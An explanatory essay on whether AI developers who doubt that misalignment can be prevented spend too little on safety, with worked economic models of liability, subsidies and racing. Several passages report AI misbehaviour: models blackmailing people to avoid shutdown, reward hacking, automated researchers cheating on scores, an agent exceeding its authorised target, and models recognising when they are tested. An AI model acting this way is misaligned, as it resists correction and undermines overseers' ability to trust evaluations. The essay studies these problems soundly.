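# Do AI developers who believe misalignment cannot be prevented spend too little on safety, and could subsidies and partial liability correct it?

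## What does it mean to believe that misalignment cannot be prevented?

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. A system is misaligned when it pursues aims they did not intend. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) use the terms this way in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, which studies cases where developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what a system does. Much misalignment is minor, such as a chatbot that agrees with whatever its user believes. The case for large safety budgets rests on misalignment that could cause a catastrophe.

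Developers can lower the chance of catastrophe by hiring safety researchers, setting aside computing power for tests and monitoring their models in use. Safety spending is the total of the money, staff and compute that go into this work. A developer can consistently believe that the danger is grave and that paying to reduce it is pointless, just as a householder who expects a flood to rise above the roof has no reason to buy sandbags. An unpreventability belief is a developer's belief that its own safety work barely changes the chance of catastrophe, whether that chance is high or low.

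### The level of risk and the effect of effort

The level of risk is the probability of a catastrophe, and the effect of effort is how much safety work lowers that probability. A developer that weighs costs against benefits should base its safety spending on the effect of effort rather than the level of risk. For example, two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, would each lose $10 billion of their own in a catastrophe, and each can buy a safety programme for $100 million. (All figures are illustrative, not estimates.)

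Alder puts the risk at 50% and thinks that the programme would bring it down to 40%. A cut of ten percentage points in the chance of losing $10 billion is worth $1 billion on average, ten times the price, so Alder pays. Birch puts the risk at only 5% and thinks that the programme would bring it down to 4.9%. A tenth of a point is worth $10 million, and Birch keeps its money. Suppose that Birch then becomes much more afraid and raises its estimate to 95%. If it expects the programme to leave the risk at 94.9%, the programme is still worth $10 million and Birch still declines. In general:

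value of the programme = (risk without it − risk with it) × the developer's own loss

Perceived effectiveness (θ) is the fraction of the true risk reduction that the developer expects. If the programme would remove one point of risk but Birch expects it to remove a tenth of a point, Birch's θ is 0.1. A developer with an accurate view has a θ of 1, and one that believes nothing works has a θ of 0.

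Public argument about AI risk is mostly about how large the risk is. The reply *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* disputes a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that an AI takeover is more than 98% likely. *No, alignment isn’t solved*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance of things going very badly at 25%. It also reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. None of these numbers measures how much risk another $100 million of safety work would remove.

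In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025), chief scientist at the research organisation Redwood Research, argues that "risk is very elastic to how much people try". He put the risk of an AI takeover at 75% if almost nobody works on the problem and at 7% under the most ambitious plan, but has since written that he expects a significantly smaller reduction. The figures are one researcher's judgment, and the most ambitious plan depends on international coordination that no single firm can supply.

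### Three reasons for the belief, and how optimism differs

A developer may think it cannot control the risk because it believes alignment is technically unsolvable, or unsolvable in the time left. On this view, nobody's safety spending helps, whether it is a start-up's or a government's.

A developer may instead think that alignment is possible but that its rivals will cause the catastrophe anyway. Careful work on its own system then protects no one from theirs, and the delay may lose it customers. Economists study this situation with racing models, in which developers trade care against speed. Or a developer may think it is too small to matter. A firm with a small share of the world's AI research can see its safety budget much as a voter sees a single ballot, even if it expects every other firm to be careful.

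The technical reason is a claim about what research can achieve, so a developer that wrongly accepts it has misjudged its own work. The argument from rivals and the argument from size can both be accurate. If ten firms can each reduce the risk by only one point, and all ten decline to act for that reason, ten points of avoidable risk remain even though each firm is right about its own limit. Better evidence about alignment methods would not solve this problem, because none of the firms is mistaken about the methods.

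In practice, the reasons are probably mixed. If alignment is unsolvable, the obvious conclusion is to stop building dangerous systems, and MIRI accordingly calls for a halt to AI development until someone solves the problem. A developer that shares MIRI's pessimism but keeps building must also believe something else, most plausibly that somebody else would build the system otherwise. Yudkowsky's pessimism has two parts. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes his 2022 post, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, which says that humanity "isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". The second part is a prediction about effort, and it leaves open what a serious effort would achieve.

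Optimism, the belief that there is little risk, can lead to the same budget. Suppose a third developer, Cedar, puts the risk at 0.1% and thinks that the $100 million programme would halve it. Cedar believes the programme works, but declines it because halving such a small risk has an expected benefit of only $5 million. An outsider who sees only the accounts cannot tell Cedar from Birch, even if Birch puts the risk of disaster at 95%.

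Real examples of optimism are easy to find. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reject the case for catastrophe in reply to critics who say their company's work will destroy the world. Transformer describes the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He thinks current methods will be enough. He was deciding about his career, not a company's budget, but his choice shows that confidence can reduce safety work, as despair might. The two attitudes call for different evidence, because Cedar would reconsider if it saw proof of danger, while the frightened Birch already accepts the danger and would need proof that precautions work.

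### Can safety work prevent misalignment?

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) makes a careful technical case that misalignment cannot be prevented, even if everyone agrees on what a system should do. A developer could try to verify the finished system, but for sufficiently expressive systems no general procedure can decide whether an alignment property holds for every possible input. The developer could also monitor the system in use, but Großmann cites a proof that some language models have harmful prompts that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones.

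Training poses a different problem, because developers train on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want, and strong optimisation can raise the proxy score at the expense of what they want. A model may also behave differently when its inputs suggest that it is in training. Finally, rare failures add up. A system that fails once in ten million uses will fail about a hundred times in a billion.

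Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, goes much further and claims five independent proofs of impossibility. One is that, among all policies (rules for choosing actions), the safe ones have measure zero, so a policy picked at random would almost surely be unsafe. But developers do not pick policies at random, so even a sound proof of this would not show that training cannot move a system closer to safety. Another is that training for greater capability generally works against safety. That would make safety work harder and more expensive, but not useless.

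Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, offer a more limited theorem about highly capable systems that maximise a fixed objective defined by outcomes. It gives conditions under which such a system leads to catastrophe. To write a safe objective under these conditions, the designer would have to convey a prohibitive number of bits about human preferences. Simple or random behaviour is still safe, and a system with the right limit on its capabilities is both safe and useful. A developer persuaded by the theorem therefore has a reason to move money from better objectives to limits on capability, but no reason to give up on safety.

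Another argument is that alignment might be solvable in principle but not in time. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) sets out the thesis of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, that loss of control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. MIRI's own 2025 statement, *The Problem*, does not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two. The argument from time seems a stronger reason to believe misalignment cannot be prevented than the mathematical argument, since it depends only on a short deadline and slow research, not on a theorem.

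Most of the formal results concern whether alignment can be guaranteed, but safety spending is worthwhile if it reduces risk enough to justify the cost. Großmann grants that alignment work remains an important form of risk control, and he describes the computational results as worst cases that leave room for success on narrow problems. Misalignment also doesn't automatically lead to catastrophe. Uuk and colleagues point out that sufficient safety measures might keep even an unaligned system under control. A developer who believes misalignment cannot be prevented could therefore still have good reason to pay for containment.

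Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, makes the strongest case on the other side in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Early in 2025 he was worried enough about the newest models to write an internal memo. Anthropic's later models did better on automated audits, in which one AI system tries to provoke another into misbehaviour and a third judges the result. Leike's main lesson is that simple interventions work. Several earlier models would blackmail people to prevent their own shutdown, a form of agentic misalignment. Anthropic added some training examples, prompts and reward data aimed at this behaviour, and its measured rate fell to "essentially 0".

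Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) give a fuller measurement in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They set Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, which are AI agents, to work on ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (caving in to a user's beliefs) and reward hacking (exploiting a loophole in the goal). The agents proposed training methods and tried them on small open models, with about 30 minutes of training on one chip per attempt. A method counted only if it did not significantly damage the model's general abilities.

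For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a test that the agents had never seen. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. But the gains were partial. In comparison runs on sycophancy, the complete set-up closed roughly 23% to 29% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. In a separate trial, an agent spent about 60 hours on an early version of the commercial model Claude Opus 4.8. It reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run.

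These results count against a developer's doubt that safety work has any effect, since cheap effort produced a measurable change. But Chen and colleagues could improve only what existing tests measure, and there may not yet be tests for the failures that would cause a catastrophe. They also did not check whether the gains survive extensive further training, and they found that 2.4% of the methods involved cheating, mostly through repeated submissions in the hope of a lucky score.

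OpenAI's figures for its GPT-6 Astra model are more dramatic and harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. After OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI also tested whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. It reports that Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and that Astra never did.

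A lower score can mean that a model behaves better or that it recognizes tests better. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's written reasoning has become harder to monitor. Transformer reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found its tests less informative because Astra so often showed awareness of being tested. More generally, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that reliable testing before release has become harder as models more often distinguish tests from real use.

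On balance, the evidence counts heavily against the belief that safety work has no effect on present systems and known failures. The evidence is much weaker for systems more capable than people. Leike himself says that researchers still work "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what their models produce, and he calls the alignment of superintelligence unsolved. A developer that fears only such future systems can accept every measurement above and still believe that misalignment cannot be prevented. It would then need a reason to think that current methods will stop working entirely, and neither side has data on that yet.

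### Who bears the harm, and who pays for care

Even a developer with accurate beliefs may neglect losses that fall on other people, which economists call external harm. Suppose a catastrophe would cause society as a whole to lose $1,000 billion, including $10 billion lost by Alder. The other $990 billion is external harm. Alder would bear 1% of the total harm and, if it counted only its own losses, would ignore the other 99%.

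Liability law can move part of that loss back to the developer. Under strict liability, a developer must pay for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if its care fell below a required standard. Courts are supposed to judge that care by what was knowable at the time, not by the outcome, a point Großmann also makes. Liability can be partial, in which case the developer pays for only a fraction of the harm.

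A developer is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages. A firm with $20 billion in assets would lose everything whether it owed $20 billion or $990 billion, so the larger claim deters it no more than the smaller one. After the worst catastrophes, there might also be no court left to hear the claim.

A subsidy lowers a developer's cost of safety work without changing how much it expects that work to save. The state pays part of the cost before any harm occurs, and does so even if none ever does. With a subsidy rate of 40%, Birch's $100 million programme would cost it $60 million, but Birch would still expect the programme to save it only $10 million.

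## Does the belief lead a single developer to spend too little?

Birch declined its $100 million programme because it expected the programme to save it only $10 million. A real developer can usually choose any budget, not just all or nothing, so it is harder to determine how much the belief that misalignment cannot be prevented lowers its spending.

Ehrlich and Becker (1972), in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, distinguished self-protection, which lowers the probability of a loss, from self-insurance, which lowers its size. A lock on the door is self-protection, and a spare copy of the family photographs is self-insurance. Safety spending, in the sense used here, is self-protection.

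The economics of accident law starts from the same idea but adds a victim. In the basic model, which Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out, someone spends x on care, and p(x) is the probability of an accident that causes harm h. More care lowers the probability, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the dollar before. The expected cost to society is:

x + p(x) × h

The best level of care for society minimizes this sum. At that level, the last dollar spent on care prevents one dollar of expected harm. Anyone who has to pay for the whole harm faces the same sum and will choose that level. Shavell credits this result to a 1973 paper by Brown.

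An AI developer can depart from it in two ways. It may bear only a fraction β of the harm, and its perceived effectiveness θ may be below 1. It then minimises its spending plus its own expected loss:

x + β × p_d(x) × h

Here p_d(x) is the developer's estimate of the probability. In the model, the developer is risk-neutral, so it treats a 1% chance of losing $100 billion the same as a certain loss of $1 billion.

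### A worked example

Suppose that a catastrophe would cost society $1,000 billion and that the developer would bear 5% of this, or $50 billion, so β is 0.05. With no safety spending the risk is 10%. Two points of that risk will remain however much anyone spends, and safety work can remove the other eight. (These figures, and all those calculated from them, are illustrative arithmetic, not estimates of real risk.) With x in billions of dollars, the true risk is:

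p(x) = 0.02 + 0.08e^(−x)

The term e^(−x) starts at 1 and halves with every additional $0.69 billion spent, so the first $0.69 billion removes four points of risk, the next removes two, and the next removes one. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses a curve of the same shape for the risk of human extinction.

The developer agrees that the risk is 10% without safety spending, but believes that each reduction is only θ times its true size:

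p_d(x) = 0.10 − 0.08θ(1 − e^(−x))

For society, an extra dollar of safety spending prevents 80e^(−x) dollars of expected harm. That equals one dollar when x is ln 80, or 4.38, where ln is the natural logarithm. Society's best budget is therefore $4.38 billion, which leaves a risk of 2.1%. The developer counts only the fraction β of the harm and the fraction θ of the effect, so it chooses:

x = ln(80θβ), or zero if that is negative

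| | Safety spending ($bn) | True risk | Expected cost to society, including the spending ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for society | 4.38 | 2.1% | 25.4 |
| Developer, θ = 1 | 1.39 | 4% | 41.4 |
| Developer, θ = 0.5 | 0.69 | 6% | 60.7 |
| Developer, θ = 0.25 or less | 0 | 10% | 100 |

The last row shows that a developer may spend nothing on safety work even if it believes the work does some good. At a θ of 0.25, the developer expects the first dollar to save only one dollar of its own loss, and each later dollar to save less.

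The result depends heavily on the share of harm that the developer bears. If it bore all of the harm, it would still spend $3 billion at a θ of 0.25, and would stop spending only if it thought safety work was less than one-eightieth as effective as it really is. If it bore 1%, as Alder did in the earlier example, it would spend nothing even with an accurate view, so believing that misalignment is unpreventable could not lower its budget further. Partial disbelief matters most between these extremes, where a developer bears enough of the harm to fund safety work it trusts but not enough to fund work it thinks is unlikely to succeed.

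The result also depends on the curve being smooth. Peter (2025), in *The Self-Protection Problem*, notes that even the simplest version of this model may not have a neat single solution. Suppose safety work achieves nothing until a $3 billion programme is complete, then removes all eight points of risk at once. A developer with $50 billion at stake would value the finished programme at $4 billion and buy it. If its θ fell to 0.7, it would value the programme at $2.8 billion and spend nothing, so a mild underestimate would have the same result as complete fatalism.

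### How much of the shortfall comes from the belief?

As long as the developer spends something, the shortfall divides neatly into two parts:

shortfall = ln(1/β) + ln(1/θ)

When θ is 0.5, the developer spends $3.69 billion too little. External harm accounts for $3.00 billion of this shortfall and the belief accounts for $0.69 billion.

The drop in spending is a poor guide to the rise in risk, though. In the table, external harm alone raises the risk from 2.1% to 4%. Lowering θ from 1 to 0.25 then raises it to 10%, although this cuts spending by only $1.39 billion. The risk rises so much because the belief removes the first dollars of the budget, which reduce risk the most.

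The division also becomes less clear once spending reaches zero. For a complete fatalist, the shortfall is the whole $4.38 billion. The belief accounts for $1.39 billion of it if the comparison starts with a developer that bears 5% of the harm, but for all of it if the comparison starts with one that bears all the harm. Correcting only one cause may then achieve nothing, because a complete fatalist sees no reason to spend even when liable for the entire harm.

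*Longevity, Genes and Efforts* (Leroux, Pestieau and Ponthiere, 2010) separates these causes in a model of spending on preventive health care. It treats people's misperceptions about survival as one reason for the state to intervene and the effects of their choices on others as another.

External harm almost certainly exists. The *International AI Safety Report* points out that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, and that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models firms that deploy AI agents and decide how much to spend on checking the agents' work. This spending falls to the lowest feasible level as the firms' exposure to the cost of failures approaches zero. Exposure includes insurance requirements and lost reputation as well as court awards. Neither work measures what share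 of a catastrophe a developer expects to bear, so the 5% in the example is an assumption.

### Fatalists in economic theory

The closest published theory of the belief itself concerns people who face ordinary losses. Etner and Jeleva (2012), in *Underestimation of probability modifications*, use the word "fatalist" for someone who reacts too little to changes in probability. They imagine a person who can pay a certain amount to make a bad outcome slightly less likely. One person is more fatalist than another if the first refuses every such offer that the second refuses. In the simplest version of their theory, the person accepts only if:

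payment < slope × fall in probability × difference between the good and bad outcomes

The slope is 1 for a realist, who gives changes in probability their full weight, and no more than 1 for a fatalist. It has the same function as θ. Etner and Jeleva prove, for two broad families of preferences, that a more fatalist person spends less on self-protection.

Risk aversion has no such clear effect on spending. Self-protection costs money whether or not it works, and a developer that pays for it and suffers the loss anyway ends up worse off than if it had not paid. A more risk-averse developer may therefore spend more or less than a less risk-averse one, so fear of catastrophe may not offset the effect of fatalism.

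Fatalism in this theory also differs from pessimism. In one of the models, people give extra weight to the best and worst possible outcomes. Someone who considers only the worst outcome is a fatalist, and so is someone who considers only the best, because both ignore the odds of the outcomes in between.

Etner and Jeleva's fatalist may know exactly how much a precaution would lower the risk and still give the change too little weight. A developer with a low θ has instead misjudged the precaution's effect, and better evidence could change its mind.

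Etner and Jeleva also cite experiments by Bruhin and colleagues that sorted people into three types by how they weigh probabilities. Two of the three types looked fatalist for probabilities between 10% and 90%. This is weak support for applying the theory to AI developers, because the experiments tested laboratory subjects and developers may be thinking about risks of a few percent, which fall below that range. If developers are fatalists, the reasons given earlier are a more likely explanation than a general human habit.

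In *Health Prevention and Savings*, Etner and Jeleva (2016) later applied the idea to people who may need long-term care, and found that the best public policy depends crucially on whether some of them are fatalists. There seems to be no equivalent model for AI developers.

### Why doubt does not justify giving up

A developer may be unsure whether safety work is effective, rather than convinced that it fails. Suppose there is an even chance that it works as well as the example assumes or does nothing. On average, each dollar then removes half as much risk, and society's best budget falls from $4.38 billion to ln 40, or $3.69 billion. If the chance of success were only one in ten, the best budget would still be $2.08 billion. Society should spend nothing on safety only if the chance were below one in eighty.

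The budget falls in these cases because safety work is less effective on average. Uncertainty about effectiveness need not reduce the budget. In *Should We Do More When We Know Less?*, Li and Peter (2018) found that such uncertainty does not change what people are willing to pay for self-protection, although it lowers what they will pay for self-insurance. In the version published in 2021, they identify cases where uncertainty raises the best level of effort.

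The same even chance would halve the budget of a developer that bears 5% of the harm, from $1.39 billion to $0.69 billion, exactly what it would spend if it were sure that safety work was half as effective as it really is. But if the doubt is reasonable, the developer has made no mistake, and its entire $3.00 billion shortfall comes from external harm. Attributing a shortfall to a developer's belief therefore requires knowing how effective safety work actually is.

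Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calls the productivity of safety research the central unknown in plans to slow AI development, and notes that nobody has measured its effect on the risk of catastrophe. The experiments described in the previous section measured changes in known kinds of misbehaviour, not changes in that risk.

Jones accounts for uncertainty about the effectiveness of safety spending by simulating a wide range of cases. The risk of extinction without any safety spending varies from 0% to 2%, and the share of that risk that spending could remove varies from none to all. He also varies how much a given amount of spending achieves. The best level of spending, averaged across the simulations, is more than 8% of GDP a year. Spending nothing is best mainly when the risk is low and the available methods are ineffective. Jones works out the best budget for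 each case separately, so the average may not be the best budget for someone who has to choose before knowing which case is real. Still, it suggests that not knowing how effective spending would be is a poor reason to spend almost nothing.

The large numbers come from the value that governments place on human life. American agencies use about $10 million per person, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Jones counts only people already alive. But he calculates what society should spend rather than what would be profitable for a company, so in effect he sets β at 1.

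Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, go further and call the underinvestment in AI safety "colossal". They calculate that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid an existential catastrophe, even on the low estimates of risk that they attribute to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. However, that figure assumes the money would eliminate the risk completely. A developer that thinks nobody can prevent misalignment could accept the calculation and still see no reason to spend more on safety.

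### What if the belief is true?

If safety work really has no effect, the best amount to spend on it is zero. A developer that spends nothing is therefore not spending too little, and a law that forced it to spend more would waste money. The only decision left is whether to deploy.

Accident law has long treated the two choices separately. Drivers, for example, choose both how carefully and how much to drive. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, judges legal rules by the benefits people get from their activities, less the total costs. By that standard, an activity is worthwhile only if its benefits exceed the cost of care plus the harm care can't prevent.

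In the example, an unpreventable 10% risk means an expected harm of $100 billion. A developer that bears 5% of that harm expects to lose $5 billion and will release the system if it expects to earn more than that. Suppose the system would earn the developer $40 billion and its total benefit to society, including those earnings, would be $80 billion. On average, releasing it gains the developer $35 billion but loses society $20 billion. If the developer bore the whole harm, it would not release the system.

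The level of risk had no effect on safety spending, but it strongly affects whether a developer releases a product. A developer that puts the unpreventable risk at 95% expects to lose $47.5 billion of its own money and would not release the same product unless it thought rivals would release a similar one anyway.

A mistaken belief that misalignment cannot be prevented can also have this effect. If the developer bears all the harm, an accurate view would lead it to spend $4.38 billion on safety and release any system worth more than $25.4 billion to it. If it wrongly thinks safety spending doesn't work, it will release only systems worth more than $100 billion. The belief therefore makes the developer less careful with the systems it releases, but also less willing to release them. When the developer bears only 5% of the harm, its willingness to release changes little, because the threshold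 rises only from $3.4 billion to $5 billion. It would still release most of the systems it would have released with precautions, but without those precautions.

There are also options between releasing a system now and never releasing it. Gan models a regulator that wants to limit the monthly risk of catastrophe without delaying AI progress by more than a year. In his scenario, the most advanced system would be about 57 times too dangerous without protection. Safety research would have to halve the danger nearly six times, which would take at least 17.2 months even if it used all of the developer's computing power. At most 30 months are available, so the regulator could not meet both goals if safety research were less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. So if the belief is even partly true, society may have to choose between more danger and a longer wait. Waiting is also risky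 because existing systems remain in use. The scenario relies on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than on measurements.

### Safety work that also sells

Some safety work pays for itself because customers don't want a chatbot that insults them or gives bad legal advice. A developer will try to prevent these failures whatever it believes about catastrophe. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses. Competition generally leads those businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The supplier may invest too little because it can't fully recover in fees the benefit that a safer model brings to those businesses.

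Commercial incentives can change the worked example considerably. Suppose that safety spending also brings in sales worth 3(1 − e^(−x)) billion dollars. A complete fatalist would spend $1.10 billion just to win those sales, while a developer with an accurate view would spend $1.95 billion. If the work that pleased customers also reduced the risk of catastrophe by as much as the example assumes, the fatalist's risk would be 4.7% instead of 10%.

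That last condition may well fail. Tsoy considers only everyday errors that more training data can reduce, and explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. A method that stops a model from being rude may do nothing to stop a more capable model from deceiving its developer.

Safety work without a commercial benefit also competes for resources that could earn money. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), starts with a developer that uses 5% of its computing power for safety research, 50% for building more capable models and 45% for serving customers. In its scenario, shifting computing power from customers to safety, mostly early on, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, and customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would otherwise have received before development was complete. A fatalist would expect to lose the same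 sales but would not expect the risk to fall. The belief is therefore most likely to reduce safety work that customers never notice, such as research on failures that have not happened yet.

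## What if the developer thinks its rivals will cause the catastrophe anyway?

A developer may accurately judge how effective its safety work is and still expect little benefit from it, because a rival's system could cause the catastrophe anyway. How much this should lower its safety spending depends on how likely rivals are to cause a catastrophe and whether anything would be left to protect afterwards.

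### How a rival's risk lowers the value of care

Suppose that other firms will cause a final catastrophe with probability r, whatever the developer does. A catastrophe is final, in this sense, if it leaves the developer with nothing more to lose. If the risks are independent, then:

chance of survival = (1 − r) × (1 − p(x))

Safety spending lowers p(x), but the developer benefits only if its rivals do not cause a catastrophe of their own. The value of its safety work therefore shrinks by the factor 1 − r. In the worked example, the developer now chooses:

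x = ln(80θβ(1 − r)), or zero if that is negative

The table shows the result for a developer that has an accurate view (θ = 1) and bears 5% of the harm. As before, the figures are calculated for illustration.

| Chance that rivals cause a catastrophe (r) | Developer's safety spending ($bn) | Best for society if nobody can change r ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 4.38 |
| 5% | 1.34 | 4.33 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 3.69 |
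| 75% | 0 | 3.00 |

A 5% risk from rivals barely changes the developer's safety budget, but a 50% risk halves it. This cut is not a mistake, just as a cut based on reasonable doubt about safety work is not. If nobody can change the risk from rivals, r, society should also spend less on making this developer's system safe, and the shortfall from external harm stays at $3.00 billion in every row.

In practice, r depends largely on how careful the rivals are, so a government may be able to lower it. A rule that cut r from 50% to 5% would nearly double what this developer spends on safety, without a subsidy.

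The formula makes two simplifications that work in opposite directions. It counts only whether the developer survives in the end, so it ignores the ten years the developer would gain by preventing its own catastrophe if the rival's came ten years later. It also assumes that the risks are independent. If all firms rely on the same flawed methods, their systems will tend to fail in the same circumstances, and one firm's care will reduce the total risk less than the formula implies.

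Health economists call this problem competing risks. In *Health investment complementarities under competing risks*, Dow, Philipson and colleagues (1997) argue that because people can die only once, they have no reason to spend money on avoiding any cause of death except the most immediate one. By the same logic, protection against one disease can make protection against another more valuable. In *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks*, Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin (1999) argue that judging a vaccination programme only by its effect on the target disease may significantly underestimate its benefits. However, Chang, an economist who extended their theory, looked for the conditions that make health investments reinforce one another and found that some may replace one another when those conditions aren't met.

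### Harms that society survives

The discount disappears if a rival's accident leaves everyone with as much to lose as before. Suppose that a rival's system carries out a damaging cyberattack. The developer's own system could still carry out another, and the two losses would add up:

expected loss = expected loss from rivals' accidents + β × p(x) × h

Safety spending reduces this sum by the same amount whatever the rivals do. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, for example, other developers still had as much to gain from keeping their own agents under control.

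A rival's catastrophe could also fall between these cases and destroy a fraction d of what the developer has at stake. The value of the developer's safety work is then multiplied by 1 − rd. With r at 50% and d at one half, the developer in the table would spend $1.10 billion. A developer that cites its rivals as a reason to spend almost nothing on safety is therefore claiming that they will probably cause a catastrophe and that it would leave little of what the developer has at stake.

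### Every firm careful, or every firm careless

Each firm's risk is part of the risk every other firm faces. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) studies this problem with two airlines that must decide whether to screen baggage for bombs. In its numerical example, screening costs 95. An airline that does not screen has a 10% chance of losing 1,000 to a bomb in its own baggage. If the other airline does not screen, there is also a 20% chance that a bomb will arrive in a transferred bag.

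Screening costs each airline 95. It saves an airline 100 if the other airline also screens, but only 80 if the other does not, because a bomb transferred from the other airline might destroy the plane anyway. Both airlines screening and neither screening are therefore Nash equilibria, outcomes in which no airline gains by changing course alone. Each airline expects to lose 280 when neither screens, compared with the 95 it pays when both do.

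*You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) contrasts airlines with computer networks. A bomb can explode only once, which limits the danger that careless airlines pose to a careful one. By contrast, a computer virus can damage every machine it reaches, so the incentive to protect one computer approaches zero as the number of unprotected computers grows. An AI catastrophe that harmed every developer, no matter where it began, would be more like the virus.

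The worked example has no careless equilibrium if the risk curve is smooth. Even with ten identical developers, each would spend about $0.90 billion, because the first dollars of safety work are very effective. A careless equilibrium is possible if the only safety work available is the all-or-nothing $3 billion programme from the previous section, which cuts a firm's own risk from 10% to 2%. Each of the ten again has $50 billion at stake. A developer values the programme at $3.33 billion and buys it if its nine rivals are careful, but values it at $1.55 billion and declines if all nine are careless.

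The chance of catastrophe is 18% when all ten firms are careful and 65% when none is. If just two firms drop the programme, it is worth only $2.81 billion to each of the others, so they have a reason to drop it too. At least nine of the ten would have to adopt the programme together to escape the careless outcome.

Real developers differ in size and risk. Heal and Kunreuther show that one firm or a small group can sometimes matter so much to the others that all the rest invest once it does. A regulator might then achieve more by persuading that firm or group than by spreading its effort evenly.

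In these games, a developer in the careful group wants to stay careful as long as it trusts the others to do the same, so reliable information about their safety work may be enough to keep the group careful. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each developer does better by being careless whatever the others do, and only a penalty or reward can change that.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two countries rather than firms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses between a baseline strategy and a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk, without knowing the other's choice. If the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks of haste, both tend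 to accelerate, although both could gain by slowing down together. If the perceived risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Whether trust is enough to stop both from accelerating therefore partly depends on how large the advantage of being first is.

### Racing for a prize that is not worth winning

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Safety lowers the risk of an existential catastrophe but delays AGI. If the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms devote a larger fraction to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe when it does.

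They also find a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Below that size, firms expect to gain from achieving it. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose that AGI has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe whoever builds it. The winner earns $40 billion if all goes well, and every firm loses $50 billion if it does not. Winning is then worth minus $14 billion on average, and a firm with no rivals would not build AGI. But a firm that stays out while a rival builds it expects to lose $30 billion. Winning is $16 billion better than that. (These figures are also illustrative.)

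None of these firms needs to be a fatalist. Safety works in the model, and firms neglect it because speed pays.

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors compare several policies, each of which helps only in some circumstances:

- Limits on computing power slow AGI down, but they can make it more dangerous when there are few firms. Firms below the critical market size may use extra resources to fund safety as well as speed. Above that size, extra resources raise the risk.
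- Mergers would reduce the pressure to race. Dziuda suggests combining fewer competitors with public support, so that the remaining firms can afford both safety and new capabilities.
- A firm that can convincingly commit to a slower, safer approach gives its rivals a reason to slow down as well.
- A public project that puts safety before speed could encourage private firms to be more cautious.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less optimistic about commitments by a single company. In his model, a catastrophe at any AI company destroys what every company has at stake, but each company counts only its own share of the danger its speed adds. If one company slows to the pace best for all of them jointly, its rivals slow only part of the way to that pace.

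Gan's scenario has three companies and starts when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning. If the companies race, they take another 18 months to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Setting the same limit for every company on the share of computing power used for capability research would stretch this to 69 months and lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 4.1%. Making every company devote 25% of its computing power to safety, up from 5%, would lower the probability only to 53.6% if they kept racing.

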